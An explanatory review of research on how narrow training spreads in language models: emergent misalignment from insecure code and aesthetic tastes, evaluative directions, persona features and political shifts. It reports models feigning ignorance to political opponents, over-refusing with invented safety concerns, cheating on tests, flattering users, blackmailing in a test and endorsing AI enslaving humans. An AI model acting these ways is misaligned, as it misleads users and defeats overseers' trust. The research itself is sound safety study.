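Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other matters of style. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 15.9 per cent of a standard set of unrelated questions, a case of emergent misalignment. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, had a notably weaker effect, so learning to state opinions can't explain the whole result, though it might in Terry's experiment. Qwen2.5-32B, the model Terry used, showed the same pattern.

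A reader of Woodruff's post objected that the model may have learned to say unpopular things rather than harmful ones. Most harmful opinions are unpopular, so the two are hard to tell apart. The reader proposed asking the model about advice that is popular but bad, such as following your passion when choosing a career. A contrary model would criticise the advice, while a harmful one would recommend it.

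Training on a taste in fruit produced a much weaker result. Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, another Alibaba model, on about 4,000 examples in which it agreed with users who shared its taste in fruit and contradicted those who didn't. They then assigned tastes in films to the model and the user, and asked the model about philosophy. The fine-tuned model treated users who shared its taste in films, and users who didn't, the same way the original model did.

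In a second version, the model learned to give vague answers to users with different tastes in fruit. The vagueness did carry over to some users with different politics. When told in the prompt that it supported the Democrats and the user was a Republican, the model sometimes claimed not to know the answer to a simple question about prime numbers, but it did not do this when the prompt only hinted at the user's politics. The researchers judged this version by reading samples of its answers, without a full count, so the result is weak evidence that training a model to treat users differently over fruit can also change how it treats political opponents.

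### National groups and goblins

Preferences can also enter a model through the people who rate its answers. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, a small project at Stanford, trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on ratings from people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned to produce the kind of answer its raters had preferred, using about 600 pairs of answers from conversations with no political or social theme.

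The American and British copies developed slightly different styles, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks. But none of the four copies reliably moved towards its own country's opinions in international surveys. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries' views slightly less well than those of other countries, though these differences could have been due to chance. The model has only about half a billion weights, so a larger one might have picked up more. Still, the result fits the idea that a preference needs some recognisable link to an opinion before it can change that opinion.

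The experiments so far used small sets of examples made for the purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a preference spreading in a similar way during the training of commercial models. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities, it accidentally gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

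The scores applied only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in those answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit, as answers that mentioned creatures became sample answers for later training. A search of the samples used for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned creatures.

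Mentioning goblins is a habit of style, and a model can have it without judging anything differently. The case is useful because nobody set out to study it. If training a model to praise a person in one product worked the same way, the praise could appear in other products, and later models could learn it from earlier ones.

### When the direction is predictable

The shifts had the clearest direction when the trained preference already goes together with certain opinions in people. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) shows this outside politics. The researchers trained ten models on the immediate reactions that people with a given belief might have to everyday events. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the training replies. All ten models still moved towards the belief, including in areas absent from the training,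 such as how they described coping with problems or explained events. The shift was about as large in those areas as it was for the kind of reaction they were trained on.

A reaction is good evidence of a belief, so it is easy to predict which beliefs training on a reaction will affect. Topics in opinion surveys are linked too. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that training a model on people's answers about one topic brought its answers closer to people's on nearly every other topic. The researchers think this is because topics overlap, as when a question about religion also concerns politics or gender. The models may also have learned something about surveys in general, such as how widely people's answers vary. Their free-form answers did not noticeably change, which suggests that a shift can spread across topics in multiple-choice answers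 without affecting conversation.

A simple calculation shows why a preference that marks a social identity could shift many opinions at once. Suppose half the people whose writing a model learned from are left-wing and half are right-wing. On environmental questions, the left-wing writers average 0.7 on the scale from right to left, and the right-wing writers average 0.3, so everyone together averages 0.5. Now suppose that 70 per cent of those who prefer country to hip-hop are right-wing. Their average is

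0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

A model that had learned to answer like someone who prefers country would therefore shift by −0.08. More generally,

shift on a topic = (right-wing share among people with the preference − right-wing share overall) × (right-wing average − left-wing average).

The first bracket is the same for every topic, so all the shifts favor the same side. The second bracket sets their size and is close to zero for jigsaw puzzles. If people on both sides like mangoes equally, the first bracket is zero and a preference for mangoes shouldn't shift any political opinion.

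This account explains the direction of the shifts better than their size, since the real country-music version moved by −0.31 on the environment. It also fits the weaker results for classical music. A taste for Brahms suggests education and perhaps snobbery, which aren't clearly associated with either party. The classical version of GPT-4.1 moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08). On Gemma, though, the opposed part was the same for country and classical music in the judge's scores, and country had the larger effect only in the forced choices.

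If these links cause the spread, creating a new one should make an arbitrary taste spread too. *Engineering the Generalisation Landscape of LLMs* describes a training method that linked a love of owls to the broadly harmful behaviour that narrow training can produce. Afterwards, several different sets of harmful examples brought out the love of owls as well. Owls have no natural connection with harmful advice, so the new link must have come from the training.

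Terry's result may then mean that liking southern teams is a weak sign of conservative politics. Plenty of Clemson football fans are Democrats. But Terry also trained his models on team names alone, while Graham and colleagues used opinions with reasons attached. He used a different model too, and nine questions instead of several hundred. Nobody has trained the same model on team names and on musical tastes, with answers of equal length and the same test afterwards, so the weak link to politics is only one possible explanation.

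### A famous person and an unknown one

In the United States, a person's opinion of Elon Musk is now a strong sign of their politics. In the polls used in the study of Tesla's lost sales, 75 per cent of Republicans had a positive view of him by March 2025, and at most 8 per cent of Democrats did. In a group with equal numbers from each party, Republicans would therefore make up at least 90 per cent of those who liked him (75 ÷ 83).

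If text on the internet reflects that division, training a model to prefer Musk could shift it to the right on subjects such as criminal justice, even if the training examples mention only his rockets. With the invented figures for the environment, a right-wing share of 90 per cent gives a shift of −0.16, twice the shift for country music.

The shift would depend on when people wrote the training text. In 2021, far fewer Republicans liked Musk and far fewer Democrats disliked him, so liking him was a much weaker sign of someone's politics. A model trained mostly on older text might associate him with electric cars and concern about the climate. His admirers' views can also differ from his own. Musk has spent much of his career selling electric cars, but Republicans are less interested in them than Democrats are. If a preference for him made a model less enthusiastic about electric cars, the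 model would probably have absorbed his supporters' views rather than his.

An unknown engineer has no supporters for a model to imitate, so training a model to prefer her should have a smaller political effect, or one that varies between training runs. The training could still teach the model to express preferences more readily, and both of Terry's versions suggest that this alone may change its answers about politics. Her name might also suggest a sex, nationality or generation, each with its own associations.

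The reasons for the praise may matter more. If the examples praise her for ignoring regulators and working through the night, a model could pick up the politics of people who talk like that, while praise for organising a union at her factory could shift its politics the other way.

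## Do models judge different things on one shared scale of good and bad?

A model's taste for country music may shift its politics because the two are correlated in people. That correlation does not explain why a model that favours an engineer might also rate her singing more highly. The model may represent many good qualities along similar directions, so that anything that raises its estimate of one raises its estimates of the others. These directions would then act as a shared scale, much like the general impression that psychologists think causes most halo effects in people.

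### Three dimensions of meaning

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and others asked people to rate words on scales such as soft to hard and ugly to beautiful. The ratings on dozens of scales depended largely on three dimensions, which they named evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies found roughly the same three dimensions in many countries.

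Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this pattern in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They found a direction for each of 28 qualities by comparing ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel". They then measured where 301 words fell along each direction and compared these positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the quality.

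Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which a set of readings varies most, so it can show how much the 28 qualities overlapped. The first three directions accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance, compared with the roughly 11 per cent (3 ÷ 28) expected if the qualities had been independent. In Google's Gemma models, the first direction clearly ran from bad to good, and the third roughly matched activity. The second was closer to vividness than to strength, with "plain" near one end and "spicy" near the other.

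### How a push on one quality reaches another

Researchers measure how much two directions overlap by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose *v* and *w* are the directions for two qualities, each with a length of 1. The reading of some activity *h* on *w* is *h*·*w*, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A push of strength *a* along *v* changes the activity to *h* + *av*, so the new reading on *w* is

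(*h* + *av*)·*w* = *h*·*w* + *a*(*v*·*w*) = *h*·*w* + *a* cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The reading on *w* therefore changes by *a* cos θ.

The table below applies this to an engineer whom a model finds more likeable after a push of 2. All the numbers are invented.

| Quality | Cosine with "likeable" | Reading before | Change | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 1.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 |
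| Competent | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 1.1 |
| Athletic | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |

The engineer now registers as more athletic, although the model has learned nothing about her fitness.

Kozlowski and colleagues found cosines of this size in one Gemma model. Many pairs of qualities had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, though many others were below 0.05. Even 0.1 is far more than chance would produce, because two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1 ÷ √4,000).

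A higher reading may not change what the model writes, so the researchers also tested the model's answers. They pushed the embedding of a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful", then asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The larger the cosine between two qualities, the more a push on one changed the answers about the other. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the average change was about 10 percentage points.

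Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on the activity in a model's middle layers, with 32 qualities and 360 words. They pushed the activity only at the word that the model was rating. Changes in the other qualities were again proportional to the cosine. Both these changes and the intended ones were much smaller in a Llama model with 70 billion weights than in one with 3 billion. The larger model seems to have been harder to steer in general, with its qualities no more separate than the smaller model's.

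If the word were a person's name, this result would be an example of spread across traits. The method resembles a preference for one person because it moves only one item along the scale.

### Overlapping features

The cosine calculation applies to any feature, meaning anything a model represents as a direction, not just good and bad. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose a related account, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens the features that overlap with it.

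A model can represent far more features than its space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap may be accidental, which would make a preference spread to arbitrary subjects. Features may also overlap because their meanings are related, in which case the preference should spread along associations that people would recognise.

For qualities such as kindness and beauty, the evidence favours related meanings as the explanation for the overlap between the model's directions. The cosines between those directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same qualities in the human survey. When Kozlowski and colleagues used a mathematical transformation to remove much of the overlap, the model's readings matched people's ratings about 20 per cent less well.

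Overlapping features could also explain the results of the experiments on musical taste, which a scale of good and bad cannot explain alone. If praising a kind of music had only pushed everything towards "good", the country and hip-hop versions of GPT-4.1 would have changed in the same way, but they moved apart politically. An overlap between the features for country music and conservatism would produce that difference. Testing this would require measuring the angle between those two features in the trained model.

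### Politics, headlines and the alphabet

Rating single words is a narrow test. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whole judgments. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activity varied most. Positions along that direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions.

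Steering along the same line changed whether the model classed news headlines as positive or negative. It also changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged factual claims about which letter comes first in the alphabet, its readings on this line correlated at 0.995 with its readings on a line derived from that task.

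The model's explanations changed to fit its new judgments. After it was pushed towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

This line may reflect agreement more than goodness. Supporting a policy, confirming a fact and calling a headline positive all involve a favourable answer, so a general tendency to agree could produce much of the pattern. The result with neutral words shows only that the push doesn't change every choice. A model that agreed with more statements could support opposing policies without rating anyone more highly.

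Models also use some of the same internal parts to make different judgments. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of five open models affected their ratings of grammar, customer reviews, chatbot answers and other texts. The tasks relied on many of the same parts in the middle and later layers. Switching those parts off ruined the ratings, and in four of the models it damaged factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of other parts. But a model could use the same parts for several judgments without placing them on one scale.

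### A direction that controls choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a direction of this kind affects decisions. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, including maths problems and pieces of fiction, and let it choose which to do. From these choices they calculated how strongly the model favoured each task, then found the direction in its activity that best predicted those scores. They call this direction the preference vector. Its predictions for new tasks correlated with the actual scores at 0.87, and at 0.83 for tasks on subjects they had left out when finding the vector.

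To test whether the vector controls choices, researchers added it to the model's activity at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. The model chose a task about 1 per cent of the time under the strongest push against it and about 99 per cent of the time under the strongest push in its favour. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

Pushing at every token changed the model's behaviour much more widely. A positive push raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 0 to 65 per cent, while a negative push made it refuse harmless requests and cite nonexistent safety concerns.

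Pushing on one passage had a more local effect. The researchers gave the model long documents that contained a routine business detail with nothing wrong in it. When they pushed that detail in the negative direction, the model warned of an ethical problem 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they pushed a neutral passage elsewhere in the same document.

Preferences that came from the prompt also stayed fairly local. After the instruction "you adore cheese", the vector's readings for tasks about cheese rose along with the model's choices. In another test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence from a love of some subject to a dislike of it. The task that matched the changed sentence ranked first out of 50 on the vector in 36 of 40 comparisons. These prompts seem mainly to have moved the favoured subject along the scale. Training could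 work differently, because a low-rank adapter acts on all text.

The vector also predicted the choices of a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, but steering with it did not control those choices. Even in Gemma, Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that predicted the model's preferences, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale for every judgment of value.

### How value attaches to a place

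In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether something neutral can gain value from the activity around it. They found a direction for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is, by comparing passages about states like contentment and relief with passages about states like dread and frustration.

In each session, a model visited two places six times each and described its experience. The places had meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers kept these descriptions fixed and had the model process the text again while they steered its activity during the passages about one zone. A model stores the results of processing earlier text and draws on them later, so the steering changed what it stored even though every word was the same. The researchers then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like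 to continue in.

The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone. The effect was robust in five of seven models. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. As a stricter control, the researchers steered along directions for indoors or outdoors, large or small, and fast or slow. In the five models that showed the effect, these directions changed the choice less than valence did.

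The researchers then rewrote the visits to describe a woman called Maya. In the three models they tested, steering the passages about Maya's visits changed the model's own choice of zone by 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering its own visits had. They also asked which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose, and that prediction moved at least as much as the model's own choice. The models had apparently attached the value to the zone itself, so it affected their answers about anyone who might go there.

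The same thing could happen to a person. If a model learns about the engineer from texts that are pleasant for other reasons, her name could gain value from them, as the faces in Walther's experiments did from the faces beside them. But Berg and Kaiser measured a choice between two zones. If the steering had also made the model judge everything slightly more favourably, both zones would have gained equally and the choice would not have changed.

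They also traced when the effect appears, using four versions of the open model OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of its training. It was nearly absent after pre-training and emerged mainly during preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction hardly changed, but training made the model's choices depend on it more. This is another way training could increase spread, because a stronger link from the scale to the answer would enlarge the effect of any preference the model already had.

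### Several scales, or simple attention

These studies each found a direction that separates good from bad, but the directions may differ. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, which allows a comparison, trained a small Qwen model to move through a maze where one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. Neither symbol had an obvious good or bad meaning beforehand. After training, the model's activity on reaching one symbol was nearly the opposite of its activity on reaching the other.

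Steering the model along the line between the two symbols affected unrelated tasks. Steering towards the penalty made the model less confident in its answers and more likely to refuse requests. It had the same effect on models that had never seen the maze, so the line must have existed before the training, which only placed the two symbols on it.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reports a cosine of 0.12 between this line and the main pleasant-to-unpleasant line among emotion concepts. By the calculation above, a push of 2 along the first line would change the reading on the second by only 0.24, so the two lines are related but far from being one scale.

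The emotion concepts come from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Williams, the main axis of variation among 171 emotions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each one is. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic, which is the kind of effect you would expect from a shared scale. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made it less likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, so its behaviour there did not depend simply on how pleasant the emotion was.

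Some changes that look like effects of liking may also come from attention. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that loving a target, hating it and just thinking about it changed a model's internal activity in similar ways, with cosines of 0.81 to 0.89 between the changes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with an attitude to an animal scored text that could not name it. The direction of their bias depended mainly on which animal it was, and the attitude affected only its size. A model trained to praise Musk might therefore change partly because the training made Musk more prominent, and training it to criticise him might have some of the same effects.

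Attention cannot easily explain the result with the zones. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the models would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question. If a zone had merely been more prominent, the models should have chosen it more often in answer to both questions.

### One person's place or the whole scale

None of these studies trained a model to prefer one person, but they give good reason to expect that such a preference would spread across traits. Training that raised the engineer's reading on "likeable" should also raise her readings on overlapping qualities, and the cosines predict which would rise most.

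For the preference to spread beyond the person through this mechanism, training would also have to push the activity along the scale for all text, including text that has nothing to do with her. If training changes the activity only where her name appears, a question about the fall of Rome will produce the same readings as before.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activity along a single direction, even on text unrelated to the training data. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, in one case to make the model always choose the risky option. They examined what an adapter added to the model's activity at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all the additions lay along one line. For risky choices, a single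 learned vector worked as well as the adapter or better. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reproduced the effects of fine-tuning with a single vector.

But a more local change can be enough. In another task, the model had to use distances to other cities to work out which real city a codename such as "City 12345" stood for. Wang and colleagues got good results by adding a vector only at the codename. Learning to prefer a person might resemble either learning about one city or learning to take risks everywhere.

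To separate the two, researchers could compare the internal activity of an original model with that of a copy trained to prefer an invented engineer. They would find an evaluative direction, *v*, in the original, then calculate for each text

change in reading = *v*·(activity in the trained copy − activity in the original).

With invented numbers, the two possibilities predict these changes:

| Text | Only her place moves | The whole scale moves |
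|---|---|---|
| A sentence that names her | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| A sentence about another engineer | 0 | +2.0 |
| A theory about the fall of Rome | 0 | +2.0 |

The researchers would also need ratings of one thing at a time, since comparisons would hide a rise in all the ratings. To test whether the shift in readings causes the shift in judgments, they could subtract it from the trained copy's activity whenever the text does not mention her. If the ratings of theories about Rome then returned to normal, the shift on the shared scale would have caused the change in those ratings. Training a second copy to dislike her and a third on neutral facts about her would show how much of the change came from attention to her.

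The answers about Rome might also change while the readings along *v* stayed the same. A shared scale could not explain that result. One possible explanation is that the model inferred a whole character from its preference for her.

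## Does a model infer a whole character from one preference?

The experiments on musical taste suggested that a model may learn to answer like people who share a preference it was trained on. More generally, if one kind of speaker is especially likely to write the training examples, learning from them may make the model say other things that speaker would say, even on subjects the examples don't cover.

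*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a version of this idea. To predict text well in pre-training, a model has to learn how different people think and write. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for instance, it needs some grasp of his views. It therefore learns to imitate a huge range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that answers users. To predict how a training example will affect the model, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

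Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes this more exact. For two possible characters, one malicious and one helpful,

odds after an example = odds before × P(example | malicious) ÷ P(example | helpful),

where P(example | malicious) is the probability that the malicious character would write the example. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 against malice, and a malicious character is three times as likely to write each example. After ten independent examples, the odds are 3¹⁰ ÷ 1,000, or about 59 to 1 in favour of malice. If both characters are equally likely to write the examples, the odds never change.

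Training adjusts the weights to make the examples more probable, without explicitly carrying out this calculation. One way to make them more probable is to strengthen a character who would write them.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Inferring a nineteenth-century character can explain this result, but a shared scale of good and bad cannot, because the result has nothing to do with good or bad behaviour.

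### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without warning the user. In one example, the code copied a file as requested but also let anyone using the computer change it.

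The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with her husband consider hiring a hitman. Another copy of GPT-4o rated 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, and none of the original model's.

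The rate of misalignment depends on the questions and the model. It was 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in weaker models and a rate of about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training on four models. A judge scored the models' answers to the same eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

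| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. In Qwen3, though, secure code also lowered the score, by about a third as much, so part of the drop came from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

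### The same code for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4o on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user explicitly asked for security flaws, for example to use in teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned.

Since the answers were the same in both versions, the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. The two versions imply different things about the person writing the code. Someone who puts a flaw into a program without telling the user is careless or malicious, while someone who supplies a flawed program for a lesson is doing what the teacher asked. By Bayes' rule, the lesson examples are hardly evidence of malice, because a helpful character is about as likely to write them as a malicious one. Betley and colleagues similarly suggest that the Assistant's apparent intent during training causes the misalignment.

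Another possible explanation is that the classroom examples may have taught the model less, because the original model would probably supply insecure code when a teacher asked for it. In experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf measured how the first step of training changed the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions, relative to harmless ones. Secretly insecure code pushed the model further towards harmful answers than the same code labelled as educational. In a related test, he added a prompt that made the bad behaviour unsurprising. This reduced the push even after he adjusted for the size of the training step, so the prompt had changed what the model was learning as well as how much.

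But the difference between secret and educational code was only about 7 per cent of the push they shared, and it did not show up after full training. The copies trained on secretly insecure code then gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the copies trained on the educational version. The control that worked clearly in GPT-4o therefore failed in this smaller model. Perhaps larger models are better at inferring a motive, which would also fit the higher rates of misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

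### Features that resemble characters

If training strengthens a character that the model already knew, researchers should be able to find that character in its internal activity. OpenAI's researchers looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller program that learns to break the activity down into simpler parts. It approximates the activity *h* at each token as

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …,

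where *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the activity accurately while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Since only a few features are active at a time, a researcher can often work out what one represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity as GPT-4o read pre-training text. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A copy trained on wrong advice about cars listed "Rob a bank" first among ways to make money quickly.

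To find the features responsible for the misalignment, the researchers compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 with large increases. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain.

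Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced them. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering away from it almost completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code but not from bad legal advice. The feature came from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, so fine-tuning had strengthened something the model had already learned.

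Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by giving high scores to its wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, yet this training caused misalignment too. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". One would expect this if a broadly bad character was already available and easy to select.

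The ten features do not all represent one villainous character. Several represent sarcasm or satire, and steering with different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend crime more often but not to make more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did lead to errors. Each set of bad advice strengthened a different mixture of features. The researchers chose these features because they caused misalignment, so the steering results alone don't show that a model activates them by inferring a motive.

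Nadaf identified the relevant directions before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Only the prompt changed, so the difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The directions he found for four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily.

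When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout training on harmful advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the share at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the untrained model raised its share from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. He may have taken away the model's ability to play any reckless character, so the result doesn't show that it can learn the narrow task without the character.

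### Malice, error and flattery

Open malice should be stronger evidence of a bad character than wrong advice, which has other possible explanations, such as ignorance. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to questions about health, careers or car maintenance. Some models learned from answers that were merely wrong, and others from answers that GPT-5 wrote while playing an evil assistant.

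Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment on other questions than training on the wrong answers, which produced almost none. The models trained on evil answers did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become incoherent. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the evil answers gave the models openly malicious language to imitate. The result also depends on the model, since the wrong answers came from the OpenAI study, in which training on such answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

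In a part of the experiment closer to a preference for a person, Su and colleagues trained some models to flatter the user and agree with everything. Models that learned flattery on one subject also flattered users on others, and flattery carried over more strongly than evil did. Measurements of the models' internal activity fit the idea of a learned character, but Su and colleagues describe that evidence as correlational.

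### How complete is the character?

A person who took on a villain's outlook would presumably describe themselves differently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether models do too. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful examples, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

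Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description of themselves in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but they had still learned harmful behaviour. The worst of their ten answers to each question was harmful for 65, 97 and 92 per cent of questions, respectively.

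The change may also have little effect on what the model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character can produce fluent imitation with surprisingly little change in its internal representation of truth, whereas emergent misalignment changed that representation broadly. A model trained to talk like a politician's admirer might therefore sound partisan on many subjects while its factual judgments changed much less.

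Some of the broad change may come from damage to a model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than from a new character. Costa and Vicente had models answer a morality questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 per cent before training to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. The models also answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training causes this damage, perhaps in addition to changing the Assistant.

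### Training close to the default character

A character can also limit how far a habit spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when no system prompt describes another one, and that this persona still influences the model's behaviour when a system prompt gives it a different role. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect every role, while the effects of training in an unusual role should mostly stay within that role.

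To test this, they taught two small models four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and passing programming tests by cheating. They used 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. They then measured

narrowness = rate of the habit under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

For example, one model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others, so its narrowness, the difference between the two rates, was only 16.6 points.

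Before the training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default. The further a prompt moved the activity, the less widely the habit spread. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

An experiment supports the idea that this is a cause. The researchers first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to cheat under that prompt, the narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so it cheated just as much under other prompts. Making two unrelated prompts more alike did not reliably have this effect.

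This suggests that praise for a person would spread more widely if a developer trained it into ordinary conversations than if they trained it only in a role such as the person's press officer. But these experiments tested whether a habit carries over to other system prompts, not whether a preference changes judgments on other topics.

### Why the model doesn't learn only the narrow task

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit all its training examples by learning to give bad advice only on medical questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn this narrow solution, but that a general solution has advantages in training.

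The team's research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes a model trained in the ordinary way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. For comparison, the researchers trained a narrow model by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. The narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

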